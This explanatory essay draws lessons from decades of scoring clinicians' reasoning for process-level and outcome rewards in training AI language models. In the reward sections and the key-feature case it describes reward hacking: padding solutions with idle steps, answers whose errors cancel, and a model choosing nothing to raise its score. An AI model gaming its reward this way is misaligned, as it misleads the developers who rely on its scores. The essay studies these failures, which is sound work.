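# Lessons from assessing clinicians' reasoning for process-level supervision of AI

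## Judging the reasoning and judging the answer

Clinical reasoning is the thinking that takes a doctor from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Since the 1960s, medical educators have tried to score that thinking separately from the diagnosis, using several kinds of examination built for the purpose. Developers of AI language models now face a similar problem. A model can write out its working before it answers, and its developers have to decide whether to judge only the answer or the steps as well. Judging the steps is called process-level supervision. Medical educators have worked on this problem for much longer, and many of their scores turned out to measure something other than what the designers had hoped.

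Two patients with shortness of breath in Dutch hospitals show why it is useful to judge both the reasoning and the answer. The first had an abnormal heart rate, but the doctor never ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), the tracing needed to rule out a rhythm disorder. The patient turned out not to have one, so the doctor did not miss a diagnosis. The second had cryptogenic organising pneumonia, a rare lung disease that is hard to recognise. The doctor investigated the case correctly but did not find the disease until a week later.

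An examiner who marks only the diagnosis passes the first doctor and fails the second, even though the second is likely to treat the next hundred patients better. Some of those patients will have the rhythm disorder that the first doctor did not look for. The mark doesn't help with teaching either, because it doesn't show that the ECG was missing.

Both cases come from *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012), in which four experienced internists reviewed the records of 247 breathless patients. They found at least one fault of reasoning in 163 records, and a wrong, late or missed diagnosis in 34. Of the 163 faulty records, 135 contained no diagnostic error, and in 6 of the 34 records with an error the reviewers found no fault. Diagnostic errors were still more common in the faulty records (17%) than in the others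 (7%). But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and may have looked harder for faults when they knew a diagnosis had been missed. Zwaan and colleagues thought this bias was small, since most of the cases they studied had faults and ended well anyway. That is a fair argument about the faults in cases that ended well, but it does less to rule out hindsight as a reason for the extra faults found in cases that ended badly.

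Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) found a much lower figure in Munich. In *Guessing right*, they gave 148 medical students simulated patients and asked them to justify each diagnosis in writing. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 80 came with a mistaken explanation and 13 were guesses. Guesses counted only if the student admitted to them, so there may have been more. Together these make up about 8% of correct diagnoses, compared with 63% in the Dutch study. The difference between students on simulated cases and doctors on a ward may explain part of the gap, but much of it must come from what each team counted. The Dutch reviewers deliberately set a low threshold and marked down every relevant question or test that the doctor left out. Braun and colleagues looked for false statements in a short explanation that the student wrote after reaching the answer.

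### What counts as clinical reasoning

The disagreement over what to count extends across the whole field. In *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions*, Young, Thomas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 625 papers and found 110 other terms used for "clinical reasoning", from "diagnostic acumen" to "pattern recognition". They could agree on how to classify only 65 of the terms. When they were choosing which papers to include, agreement between pairs of reviewers ranged from 14% to 71%, which they attributed partly to their own different ideas of what clinical reasoning is.

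Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, quote a working definition of clinical reasoning as a "skill, process, or outcome" by which clinicians gather and interpret data to diagnose and treat. They do not think any single one of these is correct. They ask test designers to say which they mean, because the choice determines what earns marks.

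If examiners treat reasoning as an outcome, they score diagnostic accuracy, and a doctor who skips the ECG but gets the diagnosis right receives full marks. If they treat it as a process, they have to name the steps that count, and different steps call for different tests: a station with an actor playing the patient is good for watching someone gather information, while a diagram of linked concepts better shows how a student pictures the problem. If they treat it as a skill, they are also claiming that the score describes an ability the doctor will bring to the next patient. A test of a skill therefore needs many cases, especially since doing well on one case only weakly predicts how a person does on another, a finding called case specificity.

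Scoring the process also has to take into account how experienced doctors think. In the most influential account, they rely on illness scripts, which are organised mental summaries of how a disease typically develops. A script links the conditions that make the disease likely, the malfunction in the body, and the signs and symptoms that follow. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe a young woman who comes in clutching the left side of her head and reports that the pain started slowly. The doctor's migraine script comes to mind at once, mostly without conscious effort, and the doctor expects the pain to be severe and throbbing and light to hurt. A few questions confirm this. The doctor may then assume that sleep relieves the headache, because that is also part of the script. If the patient turns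 out to have a fever, a second script for brain abscess becomes active, and the doctor slows down to weigh one against the other.

An examiner using a checklist can't tell whether the doctor who never asked about sleep missed something or took a shortcut justified by years of practice. And because scripts develop from each doctor's own patients and training, two experts can reason differently about the same case without either being wrong. Even when a case has only one correct diagnosis, an answer key for the reasoning needs some way to handle legitimate disagreement.

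### What a score can support

If a medical school settles on a definition anyway and writes its test, it still faces the question of validity, which is whether the scores mean what the school takes them to mean. The standard account in educational measurement comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who holds in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. Gordon and colleagues give the example of an examination that might provide good grounds for passing a student on a children's ward but poor grounds for licensing a trainee paediatrician to work alone.

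Messick's 1995 paper distinguishes six aspects of validity. Medical educators mostly use a version with five sources of evidence, which Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, set out for the health professions:

- Content: do the cases cover the ability in question? A test of diagnostic reasoning in which every patient has chest pain does not.
- Response process: do people reach their answers by the kind of thinking the test claims to measure? An examiner can have students think aloud over a breathless patient and hear whether they weigh the findings or hunt for hints in the wording.
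- Internal structure: do the parts of the test hang together as the definition implies? If the heart failure questions all measure the same thing, students who do well on one should tend to do well on the others.
- Relations to other variables: do the scores track what they ought to track? Practising cardiologists should beat third-year students on those same heart failure questions.
- Consequences: what happens once people act on the score? Cook and Hatala's comparison is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and often does not improve outcomes.

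The list gives little help in deciding which evidence to collect first, and Kane's later framework, the validity argument, addresses that problem. For tests of reasoning, though, response process evidence is an obvious place to start, because a test meant to measure a way of thinking needs some evidence that people think that way while taking it. Messick called direct study of the processes behind test answers "possibly most illuminating of all".

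Reliability, which the scheme files under internal structure, is how far a score would stay the same with other cases, other raters or on another day. In the Dutch study, pairs of reviewers read 25 of the records independently, and Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.51 for whether the diagnosis was right and 0.28 for whether the reasoning contained a fault. With so few records, the margins of error are wide and the difference could be noise. But one would expect a difference in this direction, because later findings help to settle a diagnosis, while identifying a fault in reasoning depends mostly on the reviewer's judgment.

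High reliability would not have been enough either. Messick describes two ways a score can go wrong even when marking is consistent. A test can leave out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Scores can also differ reliably because of something other than that ability, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. One case, from *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, is an oral examiner who is impressed by a candidate's clothes. Such an examiner may be impressed every time, and averaging over more examiners does not remove the effect if they share the taste.

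This variance can lower scores, as when a knowledge test uses such dense prose that weak readers fail it. It can also raise them, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against a common example, a correct option that is longer and more complete than the others. A student who has noticed this pattern can pick the right drug without knowing any pharmacology.

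Judging written reasoning raises a similar problem. When the Dutch researchers interviewed the treating doctors, 12% of the faults they classified turned out to be record errors, where the doctor reported having done the examination but had not written it down. In those cases, the reviewers were scoring note-keeping. One doctor said they usually looked at the neck veins but did not always note a normal result.

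### Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

A developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning also depends on a score. The model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward is based on the intermediate steps, usually scored by a second model trained to do this, called a process reward model. Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

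A drug calculation shows how much the two rewards can differ. A patient who weighs 80 kg needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute. The pump's syringe holds 200 mg of the drug in 50 ml. How many ml per hour should the pump deliver?

| Step | Correct working | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose per minute | 80 × 5 = 400 micrograms | 400 | 400 |
| 2. Dose per hour | 400 × 60 = 24,000 micrograms | 24,000 | 24,000 |
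| 3. Convert to milligrams | 24 mg | 2.4 mg (wrong) | 24 mg |
| 4. Strength of the solution | 200 ÷ 50 = 4 mg per ml | 0.4 mg per ml (wrong) | 4 mg per ml |
| 5. Pump rate | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 ml per hour | 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = 6 | 24 ÷ 4 = 8 (wrong) |
| Outcome reward | | 1 | 0 |
| Process reward (share of sound steps) | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Solution A makes two tenfold errors that cancel, so the outcome reward is higher for A, while the process reward is higher for B. The effect on training depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which is widely used, subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If A and B are the whole group, the outcome reward gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, and the process reward reverses those weights. Because of the division, a gap of 0.2 between two step scores produces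 weights as large as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. A judge who overlooked A's two errors would reverse the process reward's weights, and training would then favor A.

The process score is also easy to game. If B adds five true but useless steps, such as noting that an hour has 60 minutes, nine of its ten steps are sound and its reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the pump is still set to 8. A stricter rule that scores a solution by its worst step would prevent this, but it would give both solutions 0 and so no longer distinguish a solution with one mistake from one with four.

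One reason to accept these difficulties is that an outcome reward shows that a solution failed but not where. Solution B gets the same 0 as an attempt that is nonsense from the first line. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe step scores as useful mainly when the final result reveals little about where the reasoning broke down.

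The argument from safety resembles the worry about the missing ECG. A model rewarded for reasoning like Solution A's has learned a method that will fail once its errors stop cancelling, and hospital staff would want to know that before they use the pump. If developers train for sound steps, a nurse or a second program can also check step 3 before anyone acts on step 5. All of this assumes faithfulness, meaning that the steps a model writes down reflect what produced its answer. The Dutch doctors' notes did not always reflect their reasoning, even though the doctors were not rewarded for how the notes read.

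Some tasks have no answer to check. Yang and colleagues give creative writing and open-ended questions as examples, where several responses may be acceptable depending on context. Much of medicine after diagnosis is similar, since two good doctors can recommend different plans for the same frail patient. To produce a reward for such tasks, a developer must score qualities of the response with a trained reward model, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or another language model as judge. These methods can assess a finished response as well as its steps, so the lack of a checkable answer is a stronger argument for learned judges in general than for step-by-step scoring.

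The first argument against process rewards is the success of rewards based only on final results. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in coding it can run the code against tests, so nobody has to grade the steps. In their survey, Yang and colleagues credit such rewards with substantial progress in both fields, and cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a demonstration. Step labels are expensive when people supply them, and Yang and colleagues report that automatically generated labels can be worse than human ones. They also warn that reward hacking becomes more consequential as training relies more on learned judges.

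So in 2025 and 2026, the choice between rewarding the answer and rewarding the reasoning depends roughly on whether the answer is easy to check, though the two are often combined. DeepSeek itself turned to a trained verifier for written mathematical proofs, which have no short answer to match and fail if the argument has a gap. Another method in the survey, Posterior GRPO (2026), adds a reward for the quality of the reasoning behind a piece of code, but only if the finished program works. Under that rule, Solution B gets no reward however many idle steps it contains, while Solution A is still rewarded for its right answer and can still be padded.

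In Messick's terms, an outcome reward underrepresents reasoning, and a process reward risks construct-irrelevant variance. The examiner and the developer are both trying to infer the quality of thinking from a written trace, and both need evidence that the score reflects it. The parallel is limited because a model is trained on its score. A medical student sits an examination once or twice. Some will have learned to pick the longest option, and coaching can spread such tricks from one year's students to the next, but any one candidate gains only a few marks. A model in training is adjusted against its reward many thousands of times. If padding or a confident tone raises the reward even slightly, each adjustment makes it more common, until a quirk that an examiner could have tolerated is a large part of what the model has learned. Training also makes the evidence for the score out of date.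 Gordon and colleagues warn that validity evidence for a test does not carry over to a new group of examinees, and a model halfway through training is a different examinee from the one on which the developer checked the reward.

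## Patient management problems and case simulations: credit for every step

A patient management problem (PMP) is a written case in which every question, examination, test and treatment the candidate chooses earns or loses points. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which writes licensing examinations for American doctors, adopted an early version in the 1960s, and Christine McGuire's group at the University of Illinois did much to develop the format. It appealed to examiners because candidates had to work through a case instead of picking one answer from five, and left a record of every decision.

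A patient management problem opens with a short scene, such as a young man arriving at an emergency department with chest pain. Below it are sections for history, physical examination, investigations and treatment, each of which may list dozens of options. The result of each option is printed beside it in invisible ink. A candidate who chooses to listen to the chest rubs the space beside that option with a special pen, and the words "no breath sounds on the right" appear. The candidate can't undo a choice, so the examiner later sees everything the candidate looked at. In some problems, a decision also sends the candidate to a different page, where the patient has improved or got worse.

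Before the examination, a panel of doctors gave each option a weight: positive if it helped, zero if it made no difference, and negative if it wasted time or did harm. Examiners then usually calculated two scores. Efficiency was the share of the candidate's choices that had positive weights. Proficiency was the candidate's total as a share of the highest total available.

Suppose the young man has a collapsed lung. An experienced doctor suspects it at once, then confirms and treats it in five steps. A novice takes the same five steps but also selects nearly every other option on the menu.

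| Options | Weight of each | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the pain began, measure oxygen level, listen to the chest, order a chest X-ray, draw off the trapped air | +2 | +10 | +10 |
| Ask about earlier episodes, smoking, fever and leg swelling; examine the legs; order an ECG | +1 | 0 | +6 |
| Order a CT scan and liver tests | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Give antibiotics | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total (maximum 16) | | 10 | 12 |
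| Proficiency | | 63% | 75% |
| Efficiency | | 100% | 79% |

With a pass mark of 70% for proficiency, the novice passes despite giving antibiotics to a man with no infection, and the expert fails. Each weight is defensible on its own. Asking about leg swelling, for example, is reasonable because a clot that travels from the leg to the lung also causes chest pain. The problem is that the total includes many small credits for reasonable steps that this patient did not need.

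Efficiency uses the same arithmetic as the share of sound steps in the drug calculation, and it puts the expert ahead. But a candidate who asks how the pain began and then stops also scores 100%. If the examiner combines efficiency with proficiency, the ranking depends on how the two are weighted, and medical knowledge about collapsed lungs doesn't determine the right weights. A plain average puts the expert ahead by 81% to 77%, while counting proficiency twice puts the novice ahead by 76% to 75%.

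### Menus, thoroughness and experience

Students did choose more options when they had a menu in front of them. Norman and Feightner (1981), in *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, wrote four clinical problems, each as both a PMP and an encounter with a person trained to portray the patient. Sixty-five final-year students each did one PMP and one encounter in the second week of a family medicine placement, and another pair in the seventh week. In every section of the problem, they chose between 20% and 150% more options on the PMP.

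Part of the explanation is probably cueing, the hint a candidate gets from seeing an option in print. A student who would not have thought to ask about leg swelling sees the question on the list and recognises it as sensible. Rubbing a line with a pen also takes less effort than questioning a stranger. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but either way a PMP overstates what the student would do with a patient. The format and the choice of case also accounted for more of the variation in what students did than consistent differences between the students did, which is a problem for an examination meant to tell students apart.

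A deeper problem with counting steps was that beginners and doctors take much the same ones. In *Clinical problem-solving by medical students*, Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) filmed students at several stages of training as they examined a simulated patient, then used the recording to help the students recall their thinking. The researchers compared the students with a group of doctors. They also followed 22 students year by year, from before their clinical placements to their first year after graduation.

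Most process measures were unrelated to level of training, although diagnoses and treatment plans improved with it. The only process measure that rose with both training and results described which diseases the student was considering. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the reasoning process stays roughly constant from entry to medical school into practice.

This is a problem for any score based on the number and type of steps. If a first-year student and a family doctor ask similar numbers of questions and entertain similar numbers of hypotheses, those numbers can't show what the doctor has learned, which is to think of the right disease. Neufeld and colleagues observed live encounters and didn't mark PMPs, so their result doesn't show that any particular PMP scoring key was flawed. A key could in principle give most of its points to the few steps that depend on having the right disease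 in mind. But a typical PMP key spread credit over the whole work-up, which favored people who did all of it.

PMP scores were still fairly reliable. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985) compared PMPs with three types of multiple-choice question and found reliabilities of at least 0.72 for all four formats, with the multiple-choice formats highest. They also compared the scores with ratings by the directors of candidates' training programmes. PMPs measured largely the same thing as the multiple-choice questions and added little to them. This may have been the most damaging result, because PMPs were meant to measure something that multiple choice could not.

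A reliability of 0.72 is also weaker support than it looks, because some people are thorough by habit and select most of the menu on every case. Differences in this habit raise reliability, even though they are construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense.

### Case specificity and what it costs

Designers of PMPs had assumed that doctors have a general skill of solving clinical problems, which a handful of long cases would reveal. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka looked for that skill by having experienced physicians explain their thinking as they worked through simulated cases. They compared doctors whom colleagues had picked out as excellent diagnosticians with doctors who had no such reputation, and found that the two groups reasoned in much the same way. How well a doctor did depended heavily on the case, a finding that became known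 as case specificity.

The Medical Council of Canada, which examines doctors for licensure, reports in its *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) that performance on one problem typically shares less than 10 to 15% of its variance with performance on any other. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so the correlations are below about 0.32 to 0.39.

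A low correlation between cases does not make a test useless, but it makes a short test unreliable. The Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. Imagine two examinations, each with *k* different cases, and let *r* be the correlation between any two cases. If each case has a variance of 1, the total score on one examination has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*, because each of the *k* cases in one examination pairs with each of the *k* in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two totals, which is the reliability:

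reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At a correlation of 0.2, four cases give 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.50. The table adds longer examinations and other correlations.

| Number of cases | Reliability if *r* = 0.1 | Reliability if *r* = 0.2 | Reliability if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.80 before they fail anyone on a licensing test. The Canadian guidelines allow for 10 to 12 PMPs in a half-day of three to four hours, or nearly 20 minutes for each. If scores on different PMPs correlate at 0.2, a half-day gives a reliability of about 0.71 to 0.75. Reaching 0.80 takes about five hours, and reaching 0.90 takes more than eleven. The Council responded by replacing PMPs in 1992 with cases short enough to fit 30 to 40 into the same half-day.

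The formula assumes that cases are interchangeable, but real cases aren't. A short case may also reveal less than a long one, so cutting each case to a third of its length may not give the full gain in the table. Still, adding cases helps so much at low correlations that short cases would have to lose a great deal of information before using more of them stopped being worthwhile.

Doctors' performance varies a lot between cases, but the reason is less settled. The obvious explanation is that they know more about some diseases than others, so a doctor who has seen many collapsed lungs and few thyroid disorders will do better on collapsed lungs. This fits Neufeld and colleagues' finding that what mattered was which diseases came to mind. But Geoffrey Norman, Georges Bordage and colleagues, who analysed Canadian examination data in *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), found more variation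 among questions within a case than among cases. A candidate could get a patient's diagnosis right and the treatment wrong. If they are right, "case specificity" is partly variation between individual questions, and a score on a whole case averages decisions that are only weakly correlated.

### Checklists and expert ratings

Medical schools had meanwhile adopted a more lifelike test, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move around a circuit of short stations, many with an actor as the patient. An OSCE still had to be long to be highly reliable, which Newble's *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* singles out as a particular concern. It was also biased towards thoroughness, because examiners commonly scored the stations with a checklist that gave a point for each question asked or sign looked for.

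Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, tested this with 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) in family medicine, and 14 practising family doctors. Each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients for 15 minutes. An examiner filled in a checklist and gave a global rating, an overall judgement of how well the person had conducted the interview. The practising doctors did better than the students and residents on the global ratings but worse on the checklists.

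The experiment shows that the two scoring methods can rank the same performances in opposite orders. Many educators concluded that the ratings were right and the checklists wrong. But the examiners could see whom they were rating, and some of the higher ratings may reflect the fact that experienced family doctors don't look or sound like students. Hodges and colleagues also asked each participant for a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. The diagnoses therefore didn't confirm that the practising doctors had reasoned better about these two patients.

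Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years took a nine-station OSCE on three occasions, for a total of 27 stations. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in 2015 and also judged the case for checklists to be stronger than critics had thought. The most senior residents were only in their fourth year, though, and the penalty for taking shortcuts may appear only later in a career.

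Candidates can also learn the items on a checklist, whereas an expert's overall impression is much harder to prepare for. This happened in the Step 2 Clinical Skills examination, part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the sequence of tests that graduates with an American medical degree must pass. The Step 2 examination used actors as patients and gave points for each important item of history the candidate drew out. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2016), in *Issues in Simulation-Based Assessment*, report that candidates memorised lists of questions and then asked as many as time allowed. Commercial test-preparation books recommended this approach.

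A candidate who works through a list of questions raises their score without testing a hypothesis about the patient, because a question that was next on the list earns the same credit as one prompted by the last answer. The examiners dropped the history checklist and began to score the notes candidates wrote after the encounter. Candidates have to decide that a finding matters before they write it down, but scoring notes creates other problems when longer notes earn more credit.

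### Automated scoring of simulated patients

The NBME had also been working on a replacement for the PMP that would keep the detailed record of decisions but drop the menu. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* (Julian, 1990) describes an early version as an "uncued" patient management problem. Candidates typed their orders, and the computer matched them against 3,000 actions it could recognise. A committee had specified which actions were essential and which a doctor should avoid, and candidates could earn partial credit for good timing and sequence.

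Simulations of this kind have been part of Step 3, the last examination in the USMLE sequence, since 1999. The candidate reads a short description of a patient and then decides what to do, with no prompts. When Clauser, Margolis and Clauser described the system, it recognised nearly 9,000 terms for more than 2,300 tests and treatments. A candidate who orders a blood culture has to move a simulated clock forward to see the result, and meanwhile the patient's condition changes with the disease and any treatment the candidate has started.

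The score depends on which actions the candidate ordered, when, and in what sequence. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser state that the aim is to judge the process. A candidate who never ruled out a dangerous disease that would have explained the symptoms can score low even if the patient recovers. The Dutch doctor who ordered no ECG would lose marks under this scoring.

Someone still has to turn a list of timed orders into a score. Expert doctors can rate a candidate's record, but they can't do this for every candidate in a national examination. *A pilot study of the relationship between experts' ratings and scores* (Solomon and colleagues, 1992) found that experts' ratings agreed closely with the computer's scores, though the trial had only eight students and eight cases. In *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* (Clauser and colleagues, 1995), doctors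 rated a sample of performances on seven cases, and a regression found the scoring weights that best reproduced their ratings. The computer could then score the remaining candidates without the doctors. The fitted scores matched actual ratings substantially better than the raw point totals did.

Suppose experts rate performances on a pneumonia case from 1 to 9, and the regression produces this formula: start at 2, add 2 if the candidate ordered a chest X-ray within four hours, add 0.5 for each other helpful order, and subtract 1 for each risky one. A candidate who forgets the X-ray but orders eight other helpful things scores 6, the same as one who orders the X-ray in time and four other helpful things.

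So a regression can let quantity make up for a missing essential step, just as a PMP did, but its weights are fitted to the experts' ratings. If the experts always gave poor ratings to candidates who forgot the X-ray, the formula would give it a larger weight. But a formula that only adds things up can't fully reproduce a judgement such as "nothing else counts if the X-ray is missing".

The alternative is to ask the experts for their rules and program those directly. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser give the example of a rule that caps the score at 3 if the candidate has not ordered a chest X-ray before hour 4. Under that rule the second candidate gets at most 3, no matter how many other tests follow. Experts can also read such a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a column of regression weights.

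Clauser, Margolis and Clauser report that regression scores generally agree with human ratings slightly better than one human judge agrees with others. This can happen because a single judge is sometimes tired or inconsistent, while the regression keeps only what the ratings have in common. In a direct comparison on patient simulations in 1997, regression scores also matched the raters better than rule-based scores did. By 2010 the gap between the two methods had almost closed, perhaps because researchers had become better at getting experts to state their rules.

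Matching one panel of experts was not enough, because another panel's rules could produce different scores. When researchers collected rules from different panels for the same cases, the resulting scores correlated only moderately. An earlier study had found much closer agreement between regressions fitted to separate panels' ratings. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser caution against generalising from so few studies, and the way the panels were questioned may have created some of the disagreement. Still, doctors plausibly agree more about which performance is better than about the rule for judging it. A candidate near the pass mark could then pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel.

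Even so, the examination moved from regression to rules (Margolis and Clauser, 2020). Rules take a lot of work because experts have to write new ones for each case. In *Comparison of Automated Scoring Methods for a Computerized Performance Assessment*, Harik, Baldwin and Clauser (2013) compared five ways of scoring the Step 3 simulations, some case-specific and some generic. The generic methods take less work, but their scores are less close to the ones experts would give.

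### A learned reward, decades early

The regression method closely resembles how developers build a process reward model. In both, people judge a sample of reasoning, a statistical model learns to predict their judgements, and the model then scores reasoning that no person has read. The basic Step 3 formulas used as few as six or seven variables, so a committee could inspect a whole formula. Nobody can inspect a process reward model that way, because it is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

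Both methods can also learn a proxy, something that correlates with quality in the sample but isn't quality itself. The clearest case is automated essay scoring. Good writers in school tend to write longer essays, so a regression gives weight to length, even though an expert would never praise an essay for being long. The predictions are accurate as long as people write as they did before, but once writers know that length counts, they can earn undeserved credit by rambling. A medical formula that counts helpful orders has the same weakness, since good doctors may order more helpful tests even if the number isn't what makes them good.

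Close agreement with raters therefore can't establish that a scoring formula will work for candidates who try to exploit it if the agreement was measured on candidates who didn't. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser call such agreement important evidence but "far from the whole story". They add that a computer repeats any error in its scoring program for every candidate. A careless human marker's mistakes, by contrast, vary from day to day.

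Even honest candidates gain points for reasons other than clinical skill. In the period studied, each Step 3 candidate worked through 12 cases in random order. Average scores rose over the first few cases, while the time spent on each fell. Clinical skill doesn't improve that quickly, so the candidates must have been getting used to the software or pacing themselves better. Random ordering spreads this effect more evenly across cases, but practice with the software before the examination could still earn a candidate some marks.

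In a separate study, two of the three researchers asked people to think aloud while using a simulated system for writing hospital admission orders. Several said they could easily complete the task but first needed to know how it would be scored. They said they would follow the scoring criteria rather than do what they would have done in a hospital.

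## Key-feature examinations: credit for the decisive steps

A key-feature examination gives marks only for the few steps that decide how a case turns out and that candidates often get wrong. Ordering an ECG for the breathless Dutch patient with an abnormal heart rate would earn marks, but asking the man with a collapsed lung about leg swelling would not.

Medical educators first discussed the idea at a 1984 conference in Cambridge, and Georges Bordage and Gordon Page named it in 1987. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, recall that a single PMP could take up to 90 minutes. That was far too long for an examination that needed many cases because of case specificity. Bordage and Page proposed shortening the cases to their critical steps. The Medical Council of Canada replaced PMPs with short cases in this format in 1992 and kept the format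 in its qualifying examination until October 2024.

### Writing a case

*Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* tells the Council's writers to start by choosing a problem from the list of those a graduating student should be able to manage. They then decide the patient's age, the setting and the kind of situation, because these change which decisions matter. For example, a diabetic patient in a coma needs different decisions from a tired adolescent who turns out to have diabetes.

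Next, the writers ask which steps are critical and where a student at this level is likely to go wrong. They keep only two or three of these steps. New writers tend to resist this because they want to test the whole case, from first complaint to follow-up. For a patient with knee pain, the key feature may be considering septic arthritis, an infection of the joint, because new doctors are most likely to miss that diagnosis. A candidate who lists septic arthritis gets the mark, and even sensible alternatives on the list earn no marks.

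A key feature has to be a specific decision or action. "Order blood gases" qualifies, but "exclude ongoing hypoxia" doesn't, because it states a goal without specifying how to reach it. A key feature can also be an action to avoid.

Writers produce the scenario and the questions only after they have identified the key features, and they usually write one question for each. If a candidate could answer a question without reading about the patient, it tests recall and the writers should replace it. For example, they should replace "What are the maternal complications of diabetes in pregnancy?" with a question about which investigations to order for a particular pregnant woman whose diabetes is badly controlled. The scenario uses everyday language, such as "coughing up blood" instead of "haemoptysis", because medical terms help weaker candidates to recognise the answer.

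Candidates either type a short answer or choose from a menu. Typed answers suit diagnoses and treatments, but menus work better for history and examination, where candidates could phrase their answers in too many ways for easy marking. A menu usually has 15 to 20 options, and Farmer and Page recommend at least four or five wrong options for each right one. Question writers can find good wrong options by first trying the question without a menu and collecting the mistakes.

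The last step is to write the scoring key. Each key feature is worth one point, and the case score is the average. Writers can give some answers more weight than others, but this does not improve reliability. Some responses, such as selecting too many options or doing something dangerous that nobody else would stop, score zero whatever else the candidate has chosen. Sending a sick patient home in the middle of the night should score zero, but an unnecessary angiogram (an X-ray of the blood vessels) need not, because in a real hospital the radiologist would cancel it. Farmer and Page advise against subtracting marks for wrong answers, since this can separate candidates by their willingness to take risks.

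### One case and two candidates

One of the Council's sample cases is a 24-year-old woman who is 31 weeks pregnant and comes to an emergency department with heavy, painless bleeding. The likely cause is placenta previa, in which the placenta lies over or near the opening of the womb. If she has it, a pelvic examination could cause fatal bleeding.

The first question asks for the leading diagnosis, and candidates may give only one. The second lists 16 options for immediate assessment and management and instructs candidates to select as many as are appropriate. The key sets a limit of six, which candidates don't know.

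Suppose two candidates both write "placenta previa". Candidate A then orders a blood count, blood for a possible transfusion, an intravenous line and a pelvic ultrasound. Candidate B orders the same four things plus two blood clotting tests and a blood test for syphilis.

| Key feature | Rule for the point | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose placenta previa | Gives this diagnosis and no other | 1 | 1 |
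| Avoid a pelvic examination | Does not select it, or any of three other risky procedures such as swabbing the cervix; selects six options at most | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid sending the patient home | Does not select discharge; selects six options at most | 1 | 0 |
| Order a pelvic ultrasound | Selects it and does not select ultrasound with a vaginal probe; selects six options at most | 1 | 0 |
| Case score | | 1.00 | 0.25 |

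Candidate B made the right diagnosis, ordered the right scan and did nothing dangerous, but scored 0.25 instead of 1 for also ordering a syphilis test. The opposite happened in the PMP in which a novice passed by selecting nearly everything. Penalizing extra selections removes most of the reward for that strategy, but the penalty is crude. The seventh option loses B three points only because three key features depend on the same question, and a harmless blood test lowers the score more than missing the diagnosis would.

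The key also gives credit for blank answers. A candidate who writes and selects nothing scores 0.50, because two of the four key features are things not to do. This is a content-free strategy, a fixed way of answering that uses no knowledge of the case. Few people would try it in a licensing examination, but if a developer used such a key as a reward, a model that often made dangerous choices could raise its score by choosing nothing. Farmer and Page describe a device that would largely fix this problem, an answer that must be present for the question to earn any marks. If the ultrasound were such an answer, a blank response would score 0.

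### How good the scores are

Bordage and Page (2018), in *The key features approach to assess clinical decisions*, searched three decades of research and found 457 publications that referred to the format. They sorted the evidence by the five sources that Cook and Hatala use, and added cost and acceptability. They concluded that the evidence supports using key features to assess clinical decision-making at every level of training. However, they invented the format they were reviewing, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts of their conclusion than for others.

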